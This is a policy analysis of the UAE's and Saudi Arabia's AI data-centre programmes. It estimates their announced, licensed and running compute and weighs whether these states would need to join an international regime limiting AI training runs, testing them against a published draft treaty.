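# Gulf AI data centres and membership of an AI restriction regime: the cases of the UAE and Saudi Arabia

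## The Gulf data-centre programmes and the question they raise

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building large AI data centres and filling them mainly with American chips, on terms set by the US government. The biggest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW), which Presidents Mohamed bin Zayed and Donald Trump unveiled in May 2025. Saudi Arabia launched a state AI company, Humain, in the same month. Neither country makes advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, but both may end up with enough chips to affect any attempt to limit how powerful AI systems become. Anyone designing an international limit would therefore have to decide whether these two states need to belong to it, and on what terms.

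### Compute and the states that supply it

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those. To train a model, a company runs data through it repeatedly, each time slightly adjusting the billions of numbers that make it up. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

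A leading AI model cannot be trained in a practical time on one chip, or even a hundred. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of that time, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in a real training run it achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, a single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, and with all 16,000 running, the training would take around ten weeks. Leading companies have since trained models with considerably more compute.

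Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of one H100 chip. The other common measure is IT power, the electricity available to a data centre's computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. Neither measure shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions from users of an existing one, and an operator can often switch the same hardware between the two.

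Few countries can produce this hardware. Nvidia and its main American rivals design the chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and on Japanese equipment and chemicals. South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are therefore the supplier states. Each has firms that control a production step buyers cannot easily replace, so each has some power to decide who gets chips. That power is incomplete because China has its own AI chip industry.

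The United States uses this power most actively, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on commercial and dual-use goods. BIS can require an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer, often with conditions. Its main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as BIS notes in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). This July 2026 rule lets the UAE government and certain approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence.

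American controls also cover goods made outside the United States if the makers relied on certain American technology. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million for shipping foreign-made sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei without the required licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). Washington can therefore attach conditions to a chip made in Taiwan that has never entered the United States.

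The officials who write such conditions worry about two kinds of leakage. One is diversion, the transfer of chips to a buyer or country not authorised to have them. The other is remote access, in which someone elsewhere uses the chips over a network, as cloud customers do. The hardware never moves, but the end user, the person or organisation that finally uses the item, may be on another continent.

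Gulf governments are keenly aware that they depend on this chain. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his post in November 2026, Hancock (2026) asked in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* how the upheaval would affect the UAE's and Saudi Arabia's plans. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the deals rest on agreements between governments and would survive. She reported that the Gulf was more worried that Washington might become slower to approve further exports.

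### The companies in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

The UAE's programme centres on Abu Dhabi, the richest of its seven emirates, and on a group of companies with overlapping owners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler, formed G42 in 2018 (Alexander, 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*). G42 develops language models, builds applications, invests in data centres and runs a cloud-computing business, Core42. When AI came to require more money than a private company could provide, G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, created the investment company MGX, which aims for a $100 billion portfolio. G42 and MGX together own Khazna, which operates most of the country's data centres.

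G42 is a private company, but it has close ties to the state. Sheikh Tahnoon is also the UAE's national security adviser and chairs Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology. As national security adviser, he endorsed a set of AI principles with his American counterpart in September 2024. G42 also has an American investor, Microsoft, which put $1.5 billion into the company in April 2024.

Saudi Arabia has put its effort into one company, Humain, a subsidiary of the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain took over an Arabic language model, ALLaM, from the government's data and AI authority, and later merged with the AI arm of the national oil company, Aramco. It therefore aims to develop models as well as house other people's chips, as does G42.

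The two programmes are separate and to some extent compete. Alexander finds no coordinated AI policy among the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council, although they have worked together in aviation, shipping and petrochemicals. An international regime could not assume that if one of the two countries joined, the other would too.

### Why build in the Gulf

Both states depend largely on oil and gas revenue, which is volatile and will eventually run out. Their leaders took up AI early as one way to prepare. The UAE published a national AI strategy and appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and Saudi Arabia set up its data and AI authority two years later. Alexander thinks AI suits the region's economies, beyond any prestige it brings, because it could reduce the need for low-skilled foreign labour and because data centres create steady local demand for Gulf energy. Power in the region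 is cheap and plentiful, and the Abu Dhabi campus is to draw on nuclear, solar and gas plants.

The Gulf's other advantage is money. Its sovereign wealth funds manage an estimated $5 trillion or more, and $313 billion of capital flowed out of the six monarchies in 2024, equal to 13 per cent of their combined output. The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 has made the outlook less certain. Iran struck American-operated data centres in the region, among many other targets, and pre-war forecasts of budget surpluses no longer hold. Alexander, who had finished a first draft days before the war began, still expects the Gulf to remain prominent in AI, partly because the funds keep earning dividends when state budgets weaken. He argues that centralised rule helps Gulf states move quickly but also makes it easier to put capital into unproductive projects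 or reverse course suddenly.

American companies need the capital that the Gulf can provide. According to Alexander, one gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $10–20 billion or more. Four of the largest operators (Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, more than four times what they spent in 2023. Even companies of that size have been borrowing heavily. Gulf money funds data centres in the United States as well as in the Gulf. MGX, for example, co-founded Stargate, the American building programme that OpenAI and Oracle announced in January 2025.

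Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), so cloud companies could serve those users from Abu Dhabi with little delay. This is a sales argument from a launch-day press release, but it does indicate the intended business. Keeping delays short matters when a model is answering users, but hardly at all when a company is training one. A campus used as the press release describes would spend most of its time serving customers, though its chips could also train models.

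The US government has reasons to allow the sales. The UAE has promised to match its investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. Saudi Arabia raised its pledged investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion in November 2025, when the two governments also signed a memorandum on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) presents that memorandum as giving the kingdom American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. BIS describes worldwide adoption of American technology as a policy goal.

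### Partners without a defence treaty

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are about as close to the United States as states can be without a mutual-defence treaty. They are "non-allied" only in the narrow sense that they lack a treaty of the kind the United States has with Japan and the members of NATO.

President Biden recognised the UAE as a Major Defense Partner on 23 September 2024, a status that only India shared. He also affirmed an American commitment to the country's "security and territorial defense" in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024). The designation allows for joint training, exercises and closer military cooperation, but it is a political commitment and creates no treaty duty to fight. In the UAE Embassy's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026), the ambassador nonetheless calls his country "one of the most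 steadfast US allies".

Saudi Arabia's status has a different name and a firmer basis in statute. At a White House dinner on 18 November 2025, Trump said he would designate the kingdom a major non-NATO ally (Bloomberg, *Trump Calls Saudi Arabia a Major Non-NATO Ally in Boost to MBS*, 2025). He signed the designation on 13 January 2026 (Federal Register, *Presidential Determination on Designation of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The status brings priority access to American defence equipment, joint research programmes and permission for US forces to store war reserves on Saudi soil, but no guarantee of collective defence, as the Gulf International Forum, a Washington research institute, points out.

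Saudi Arabia had wanted a full defence treaty, but its negotiations with the Biden administration foundered after the outbreak of the Gaza war. In November 2025 it got a Strategic Defense Agreement instead, along with the promise of ally status and F-35 fighters. The White House's summary of the agreement mentions Saudi payments towards American costs and easier conditions for American defence firms, but nothing that amounts to a promise to go to war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio did speak of defence commitments in September 2026, when the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, were firing missiles and drones at the kingdom. Arab News' *US will honour defense commitments to Saudi Arabia, Rubio says* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We will live up to those commitments," though he declined to discuss military options.

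The Iran war tested how far such partners will follow Washington. Michael Ratney, a former US ambassador in Riyadh, and Abdullah Alhenaki describe the strain in CSIS's *How the Iran War Weighs on the U.S.-Saudi Partnership*. The United States consulted the Saudis little before starting the war, and they then came under Iranian fire. In May 2026, when Trump announced that the navy would escort merchant ships, Saudi Arabia reportedly refused to let American forces use its bases and airspace, and Washington dropped the operation two days later. The kingdom had already signed a mutual-defence treaty with Pakistan in September 2025. Ratney and Alhenaki still expect the partnership to last, because no other power could supply the air defence and intelligence that Saudi Arabia needs.

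That record suggests that it would be a mistake to design an AI regime that treats the Gulf states as adversaries, since they depend heavily on the United States for weapons as well as chips. It also suggests that they might not sign an agreement just because the United States did.

### Limits on AI and the membership question

An AI restriction regime would be an international arrangement that limits the training of powerful general AI systems while permitting narrow tools, such as a program that analyses medical scans. No such regime exists, but researchers and campaigners have proposed several. Many of the proposals would regulate computing power, because inspectors can count chips and few countries produce them. A typical rule would forbid training runs that use more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or allow them only under supervision.

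A rule of that kind can be undermined even if the supplier states and China all accept a limit, because a large stock of chips may stand in a country that has not joined (a non-party). The host state, where the data centre stands, could train a forbidden system itself or let a local company do it. A company from a member state could also rent the chips remotely to train a system that its own government forbids. Even if neither happens, the fear of it gives members less reason to keep their own commitments. The damage depends on the size of the stock. A few hundred chips outside the regime would matter little, but a cluster that could complete a forbidden training run within months might cause the whole agreement to fail.

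The UAE and Saudi Arabia may not have to be members. American companies will own or use many of the chips on Gulf soil, and American law may already bind those companies more tightly than a treaty with the host would. The supplier states could also stop selling them chips. Full membership would mean accepting every limit and inspection and having a share in decisions, but a host state could instead accept inspections and agreed limits on its data centres without any say in how the regime works. The UAE made a comparable bargain in its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, when it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel in return for access to American nuclear technology.

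The Gulf programmes raise the question of what form of participation by the UAE and Saudi Arabia, if any, a limit on AI training would need in order to hold. The first step is to estimate how many chips have arrived, since announced gigawatts are a poor guide, and to compare that compute with the size of the training runs a regime would forbid. If the compute is large enough to matter, the next step is to establish who owns, runs and uses it, and what American rules already require of those companies. Those rules achieve little unless someone can check that the companies follow them. The threat of a supply cut-off could make up for weak checks, but only to the extent that it would disable chips already in place or stop the host state from finding others. A designer needs to settle all of these points before choosing between full membership, inspection without membership, and leaving the two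 states out.

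## Counting the computing power: announced, licensed and installed

Reports about Gulf data centres quote figures for different stages of a project, so a count needs to separate computing power that is announced, licensed, delivered and running. A government can announce a campus of several gigawatts when it owns little more than the land. The US Commerce Department may later license the export of tens of thousands of chips for it. The chips then have to reach the country, and an operator has to install them and connect them to power and cooling before they can run.

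Only running chips can train a model today. If suppliers cut off a host state tomorrow, it would still have the chips already delivered. Licences limit what can arrive in the near future, and announcements show at most what a government hopes to have in five or ten years. The gap between delivered and running chips is wide worldwide. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but probably only 12 to 16 million of them were operating. Much of what outsiders know about compute in the Gulf also comes from Epoch AI's estimates.

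### Converting megawatts into compute

Companies usually announce electrical power, so anyone counting compute has to convert it. The first phase of Stargate UAE, the cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, illustrates the conversion. The partners announced about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A paid press release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that a system of 72 such chips draws about 140 kilowatts. The 100,000 chips fill roughly 1,400 systems and draw about 196 MW, which explains the round figure of 200 MW for the first phase.

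Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the computing power of the same 200 MW at 253,000 H100-equivalents. With 100,000 GB300 chips, that is about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. Epoch compares chips by the peak speed in their specifications, so actual performance can differ.

The amount of compute per megawatt changes with each generation of chips. Epoch's figures imply about 1,265 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the first 200 MW, but about 2,210 for the 800 MW that it expects to follow, presumably because newer chips will do more work with the same electricity. A megawatt added in 2028 may therefore provide 75 per cent more compute than one added now. This also makes it hard to predict how much compute a gigawatt promised for 2034 will provide.

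### The UAE

The UAE's largest figure, 5 GW, is the planned capacity of the whole Abu Dhabi campus. Stargate UAE accounts for 1 GW of that, and the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is due in 2026. Adding the three figures would count some buildings three times.

Far fewer chips have been licensed. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of tens of thousands of Nvidia chips to the two countries (Fortune, 2025), including up to 35,000 for G42. If all 35,000 were GB300s, they would amount to about 89,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of what the first phase needs. Since July 2026 approved companies in the UAE have not needed a licence, so licences no longer cover all permitted exports. Nobody appears to have published a count of the chips that have arrived, with or without a licence.

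Epoch's page on Stargate UAE, updated on 23 November 2026, lists current compute as zero. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch's latest satellite image of the site dates from 16 November 2025 and everything after that date is a projection. The image shows two partly built halls of 100 MW each and no clear sign of work on others. Epoch also draws on company disclosures and the expected availability of chips.

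Epoch made the projection by comparing the two Abu Dhabi halls with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which is more than a year behind schedule and now due in December 2026. In November 2025 the halls looked three to six months behind the Ajman building, but work on them was moving faster. Epoch therefore expected all of them to be ready at about the same time, and entered 1 December 2026 as the date for the first 200 MW. A page updated a week before that date would show zero even if technicians were already installing chips.

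Other evidence does not settle whether the first 200 MW phase has opened. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that G42 still expected the phase to begin operating in 2026 but had given no specific date. The 17 November press release on IT Business Net describes it as "supposed to be live this year". No report of an opening had appeared by 5 December. The halls are most likely close to completion, perhaps with some chips inside, and the phase will probably open around the turn of the year or somewhat later.

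Epoch's median estimate is that the cluster will reach the full gigawatt in January 2028, with 2.02 million H100-equivalents. This assumes eight more 100 MW halls, each taking about a year and a half to build, like the first two. If work on all eight had started together in December 2025, the cluster could have reached 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch thought it more realistic to expect starts spread over several months, as at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

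| Level | UAE, early December 2026 | Compute in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, of which Stargate UAE is 1 GW | 2.02 million at 1 GW, around January 2028 (Epoch AI) |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 in November 2025; approved companies need no licence since July 2026 | About 89,000 if all 35,000 are GB300s |
| Delivered | No public count | Unknown |
| Running | Nothing confirmed at Stargate UAE; first 200 MW due in 2026 | 253,000 once the first phase is complete (Epoch AI) |

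The table leaves out AI chips elsewhere in the country. IT Business Net cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that all data centres in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, equivalent to a steady 340 MW. Most of that presumably powered ordinary computing for banks, telecoms companies and cloud customers, but an unknown share powered AI chips.

### Saudi Arabia

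Saudi Arabia's plans are as large as the UAE's, but far less of the capacity is near completion. Humain aims for 1.9 GW by 2030 and as much as 6.6 GW by 2034, according to Middle East AI News. *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) gives targets for the whole kingdom of 3 GW by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034. Humain's plans probably make up most of the national ones, so the two sets of targets should not be added together.

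Humain's AI cloud had 1.1 MW in operation in September 2026, according to Ismail's *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (2026). It ran at more than 90 per cent utilisation, and its customers included the Ministry of Commerce. At the power per chip that Humain's later plans imply, 1.1 MW is enough for about 470 Nvidia B300s, or roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents. Humain had also begun installing racks with 1,024 of Qualcomm's AI100 accelerators by March, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* (2026). The cloud would have to grow about 1,700-fold to supply the 2030 target by itself.

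According to the same March report, data centres in Riyadh and Dammam were due to go live in the second quarter of 2026 with 100 MW each. By September, nothing on that scale was visible in Humain's cloud. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October the company was only inviting bids to build a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh, with an option to expand to 200 MW. That may be a different building from the one due in the spring, but it indicates that much of the programme is at an early stage.

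Humain's individual deals are hard to add up. Three of them are for chips, and together they come to up to 1.2 GW. Nvidia announced in May 2025 that Humain would build up to 500 MW of capacity with Nvidia chips over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. Fortune reported a $10 billion agreement for 500 MW of chips from AMD, also within five years, and another agreement for 200 MW from Qualcomm.

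Other deals concern buildings:

- a data centre of at least 500 MW with Elon Musk's company xAI, in an announcement by HUMAIN (2025)
- 250 MW with the American cloud company Together AI (Gad (2026), in *HUMAIN, Together AI to build new 250 MW data center in Kingdom*)
- 250 MW with the Saudi contractor MIS, up from 50 MW originally (MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*)
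- 100 MW at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast, and the 100 MW in Riyadh that Humain put out to tender

These also come to 1.2 GW, but Humain does not necessarily have 2.4 GW under agreement, because some of the chips will presumably go into these buildings. The Together AI and MIS projects, which have the same capacity and became public in the same month, may also be partly or wholly the same data centre. Work has started at Oxagon, where Sharikat Mubasher (2026) expects the first 100 MW in 2028.

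Humain's biggest chip figure is up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. If they were all GB300s, they would draw about 1.2 GW and supply about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. However, the figure covers both Saudi Arabia and the United States, so only part of it is for the kingdom, and "up to" does not commit Humain to any minimum number.

Humain's October 2026 plan is smaller and more specific. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes about 27,000 chips in two phases. The first has about 6,000 B300s drawing 14 MW, with deployment due to begin in the last quarter of 2026. The second has about 21,000 chips of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, drawing 70 MW, with target dates between June and August 2027. An unnamed American customer would use 50 MW of the second phase and Humain's own cloud the other 20 MW. The second phase still depends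 on final agreements, so the 27,000 chips cannot yet all be counted as ordered.

EconoTimes noted that Humain had not explained whether the 84 MW came on top of its earlier targets. Part of it appears to have been included in them already. In September Humain planned to expand its cloud to 35.1 MW by 2027. The 1.1 MW already running, the 14 MW of B300s and the 20 MW of Vera Rubin chips add up to the same figure. If that is how Humain arrived at its target, only the 50 MW for the American customer was new in October. At Epoch's conversion rates, the full 84 MW would hold about 170,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds as many as the first phase in Abu Dhabi.

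| Level | Saudi Arabia, early December 2026 | Compute in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, long term | Humain: 1.9 GW by 2030, up to 6.6 GW by 2034 | Depends on chips that do not exist yet |
| Announced, with xAI | At least 500 MW | 0.6–1.1 million, depending on chip generation |
| Announced, Nvidia chips | Up to 600,000 over three years, including sites in the United States | About 1.5 million if all are GB300s |
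| Announced, with dates | 84 MW, about 27,000 chips, by August 2027 | About 170,000 |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain in November 2025 | About 89,000 if all are GB300s |
| Delivered | No public count | Unknown |
| Running | 1.1 MW in Humain's cloud in September 2026, plus some Qualcomm hardware | About 1,200 in the cloud |

### Shares of the world's compute

The first phase of Stargate UAE, due at the end of 2026, is 253,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.3 per cent of the 20 million that Epoch, in May 2026, reported had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026, which would bring the total sold to about 60 million by the end of the year and reduce the first phase's share to about 0.4 per cent.

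The mismatch in dates matters more for the full cluster. The UAE's share in January 2028 would be 10 per cent (2.02 million out of 20 million) only if the stock of AI chips did not grow in 2026 or 2027. If the stock triples in both years, it will reach 180 million, and Stargate UAE will have 1.1 per cent of it. Epoch thinks current spending could also mean somewhat slower growth, between two- and threefold a year. If the stock only doubles each year, it will reach 80 million, and the share will be 2.5 per cent.

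A calculation in gigawatts gives a similar answer. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts global AI capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and about 370 GW by 2031. At the start of 2028, the world would have between 80 and 145 GW, depending on how soon growth slows. One gigawatt would be 0.7 to 1.2 per cent of that. The forecast also lists the largest projects announced outside the United States, China and Europe, including 5 GW in the UAE and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. If developers built all 8.5 GW by 2031, which seems unlikely, the two countries would have 2.3 per cent of the world's capacity.

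These shares are based on the assumption that everyone else keeps building. An AI restriction regime might stop its members from building while a country outside it continued. If the rest of the world stopped adding computing power at the end of 2026 and only Stargate UAE continued as planned, the cluster's share would be around 3 per cent.

A small share of the world's compute can still be a lot for one site. The 2.02 million H100-equivalents planned for Abu Dhabi exceed the roughly 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. The first phase alone is nearly as large as Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI has rented to Anthropic. But the largest American sites are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *AI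 data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### How a ranking gave the UAE 23 million H100-equivalents

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a widely repeated ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, gives a very different picture. It placed the UAE second in the world with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, behind the United States with 39.7 million and ahead of Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million. China came seventh with 400,000. The UAE's figure is larger than the 20 million that Epoch later estimated for all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The ten countries in the ranking add up to about 79 million, four times Epoch's total.

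The ranking's figures are also inconsistent with each other. It lists about 188,000 AI chips for the UAE. To supply 23.1 million H100-equivalents, each chip would have to match 123 H100s, whereas a GB300 matches about 2.5. The Saudi figures have the same problem, with 54,000 chips listed as supplying 7.2 million H100-equivalents.

TRG took its data from an Epoch dataset of AI clusters and most likely added planned sites to existing ones, though it does not say so. It is otherwise hard to explain why it lists 6.4 GW of power capacity across eight clusters in the UAE, when all the country's data centres, AI or not, drew an average of about 340 MW in 2025. Builders only began clearing land for the first two halls of Stargate UAE in June of that year. The total looks very much like the 5 GW campus plus some other projects, possibly with Stargate UAE counted a second time as a separate cluster.

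Planned sites would also explain the mismatch with the chip count. A developer usually announces a planned site's power, from which an analyst can estimate compute, but may not yet have decided how many chips to install. If a spreadsheet lists power and compute for these sites but leaves the number of chips blank, they add to the power and compute totals but not to the chip total, which then looks small by comparison.

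The figure of 23.1 million H100-equivalents is too high even for planned capacity. Epoch's later projection for Stargate UAE implies that 6.4 GW would hold between 8 and 14 million. A regime designer who relied on the ranking would treat the UAE as an AI power second only to the United States, even though its flagship cluster had not yet opened.

### Attacks and the redesign of the campus

The Iran war has made even the nearer dates less certain. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map supposedly showing its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

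The UAE is reconsidering the layout of its planned AI data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six people familiar with the matter. Four of them expected data centres across the country instead of the single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials are considering air defences, electronic jamming equipment and underground construction. Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains in the northern and eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling are also likely.

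Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how much the changes would affect costs and timing. G42 responded that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. Both statements can be true, because the redesign mainly concerns later construction. Two of the sources expected the first phase to go ahead with some added protection from aerial attack, and only the rest to move elsewhere.

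The war therefore casts the most doubt on the 5 GW, less on the 1 GW cluster and the least on the first 200 MW. Epoch based its January 2028 date for the 1 GW cluster on what was visible three months before the war began, and its published reasoning does not account for redesign, hardening or further attacks. A later date now seems more likely than an earlier one. Dispersal would also require a separate grid connection and cooling system at each site, and inspectors would have more places to visit.

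### Electricity

At full load, the 5 GW campus would use 51.7 TWh a year, equal to 30 per cent of all the electricity the UAE used in 2025. This estimate uses IT Business Net's assumption that cooling and other overheads add 18 per cent to the power the computers use. On the same basis, the first 200 MW would need 236 MW from the grid, or 2.1 TWh a year, and the 1 GW cluster would need 10.3 TWh. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts the campus at a quarter of current demand, which is the share for 5 GW without the overheads.

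Those are upper limits, since no data centre runs at full load all year. At 70 per cent utilisation, the 1 GW cluster would still need about 7.2 TWh a year, more than the roughly 6 TWh that Wood Mackenzie forecast in March 2026 for all UAE data centres combined in 2030. That forecast is only about 3 TWh above the 2025 level, an increase that would cover the first phase of Stargate UAE and little else.

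According to the press release, Wood Mackenzie was forecasting demand for the kind of space that banks, telecoms companies and cloud providers rent, and left out a giant AI campus. The gap suggests that the campus needs generation beyond what such forecasts cover, but it does not prove that the UAE will run short of power. Supplying the campus is harder because its chips would draw power on August nights, when air conditioners are running hard and solar farms produce nothing.

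In Saudi Arabia, the grid may be a bigger constraint than generation. Al-Kinani reports that the 3 GW target for 2030 may require another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity, along with high-voltage substations and large-scale battery storage. Humain's borrowing points to the same problem. On 8 November 2026 it signed two loan agreements with the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund (Nexithon Technologies, *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs*, 2026). One provides up to $293 million for chips drawing about 25 MW, and the other up to $373 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW.

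Humain is thus preparing power connections for 40 times as much capacity as the chips in the same financing will use. Such connections make later growth quicker, since an operator can install chips in months once a site has power. New substations and transmission lines are also hard to hide, and they would be a better early sign that a Saudi announcement will turn into compute than another agreement with a chip company.

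## Whether this much computing power matters to a limit on AI training

A stock of chips matters to a limit on AI training if someone could use it to break the limit before others could respond. The number of chips needed depends on where the limit is set, and proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. One of the strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 its governance team published a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist and calls its numbers best guesses, but the draft is specific enough to test the Gulf projects against.

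### The draft agreement's limits

The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Every member state would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check the training code against a list of permitted techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

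These limits are low. Meta used 38 times the banned amount of computing power to train Llama 3.1 in 2024, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will get more capability from the same amount of computing power. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical tools or self-driving cars.

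To make the limits enforceable, the draft would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Members would have 120 days to register all larger clusters and bring them into declared sites, where inspectors could use cameras, power readings and restrictions on the links between chips to check what the hardware was doing. The draft lists a single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips as an example of a cluster that needs monitoring. The first phase of Stargate UAE is to have about 1,400 racks of the next model, the GB300.

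### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues think a halt by the United States and China alone would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Their draft therefore puts heavy pressure on non-members. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would need the coalition's permission to sell them ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or newer technology. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, which gives states a reason to join. Non-members could still rent chips located in member states, where inspectors would monitor them, although Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of banning that too in their commentary.

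Refusing to sell chips works best against a state that has few to begin with. If the UAE stayed out of the regime after Stargate UAE had opened, a refusal to sell would deny it replacements, but its existing chips would keep running. A member would have to surrender or disable its clusters before withdrawing, whereas a state that had never joined would have no such obligation. Members could monitor that state with satellites and other intelligence, but they would have no right to inspect its data centres.

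The remaining tools are sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. The draft's definitions treat any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. Read literally, they would expose a country that had not joined to attack for training a mid-sized Arabic chatbot, though the response would have to be necessary and proportionate. A threat to strike Abu Dhabi would be hard to believe, because the strike would hit a cluster built for an American company, close to a base that hosts American troops.

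### How long a forbidden run would take

With the H100's exact peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 40 per cent utilisation as before, the first phase of Stargate UAE would manage:

253,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 10^20 FLOP per second

At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes a thousand times as long, about 116 days. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The same method gives the times for other clusters:

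| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster under the draft | 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| One rack of 72 GB300s | About 180 | 5 months | 440 years |
| Humain's cloud in September 2026 | About 1,200 | 24 days | 67 years |
| Humain's dated plans, to August 2027 | About 170,000 | 4 hours | 6 months |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 253,000 | Under 3 hours | 116 days |
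| Stargate UAE, full cluster | 2.02 million | 21 minutes | 2 weeks |

Both Stargate rows use projections by Epoch AI, but Humain's small cloud was already running in September. It has 75 times the compute that the draft would leave unmonitored and could complete a banned training run in under a month.

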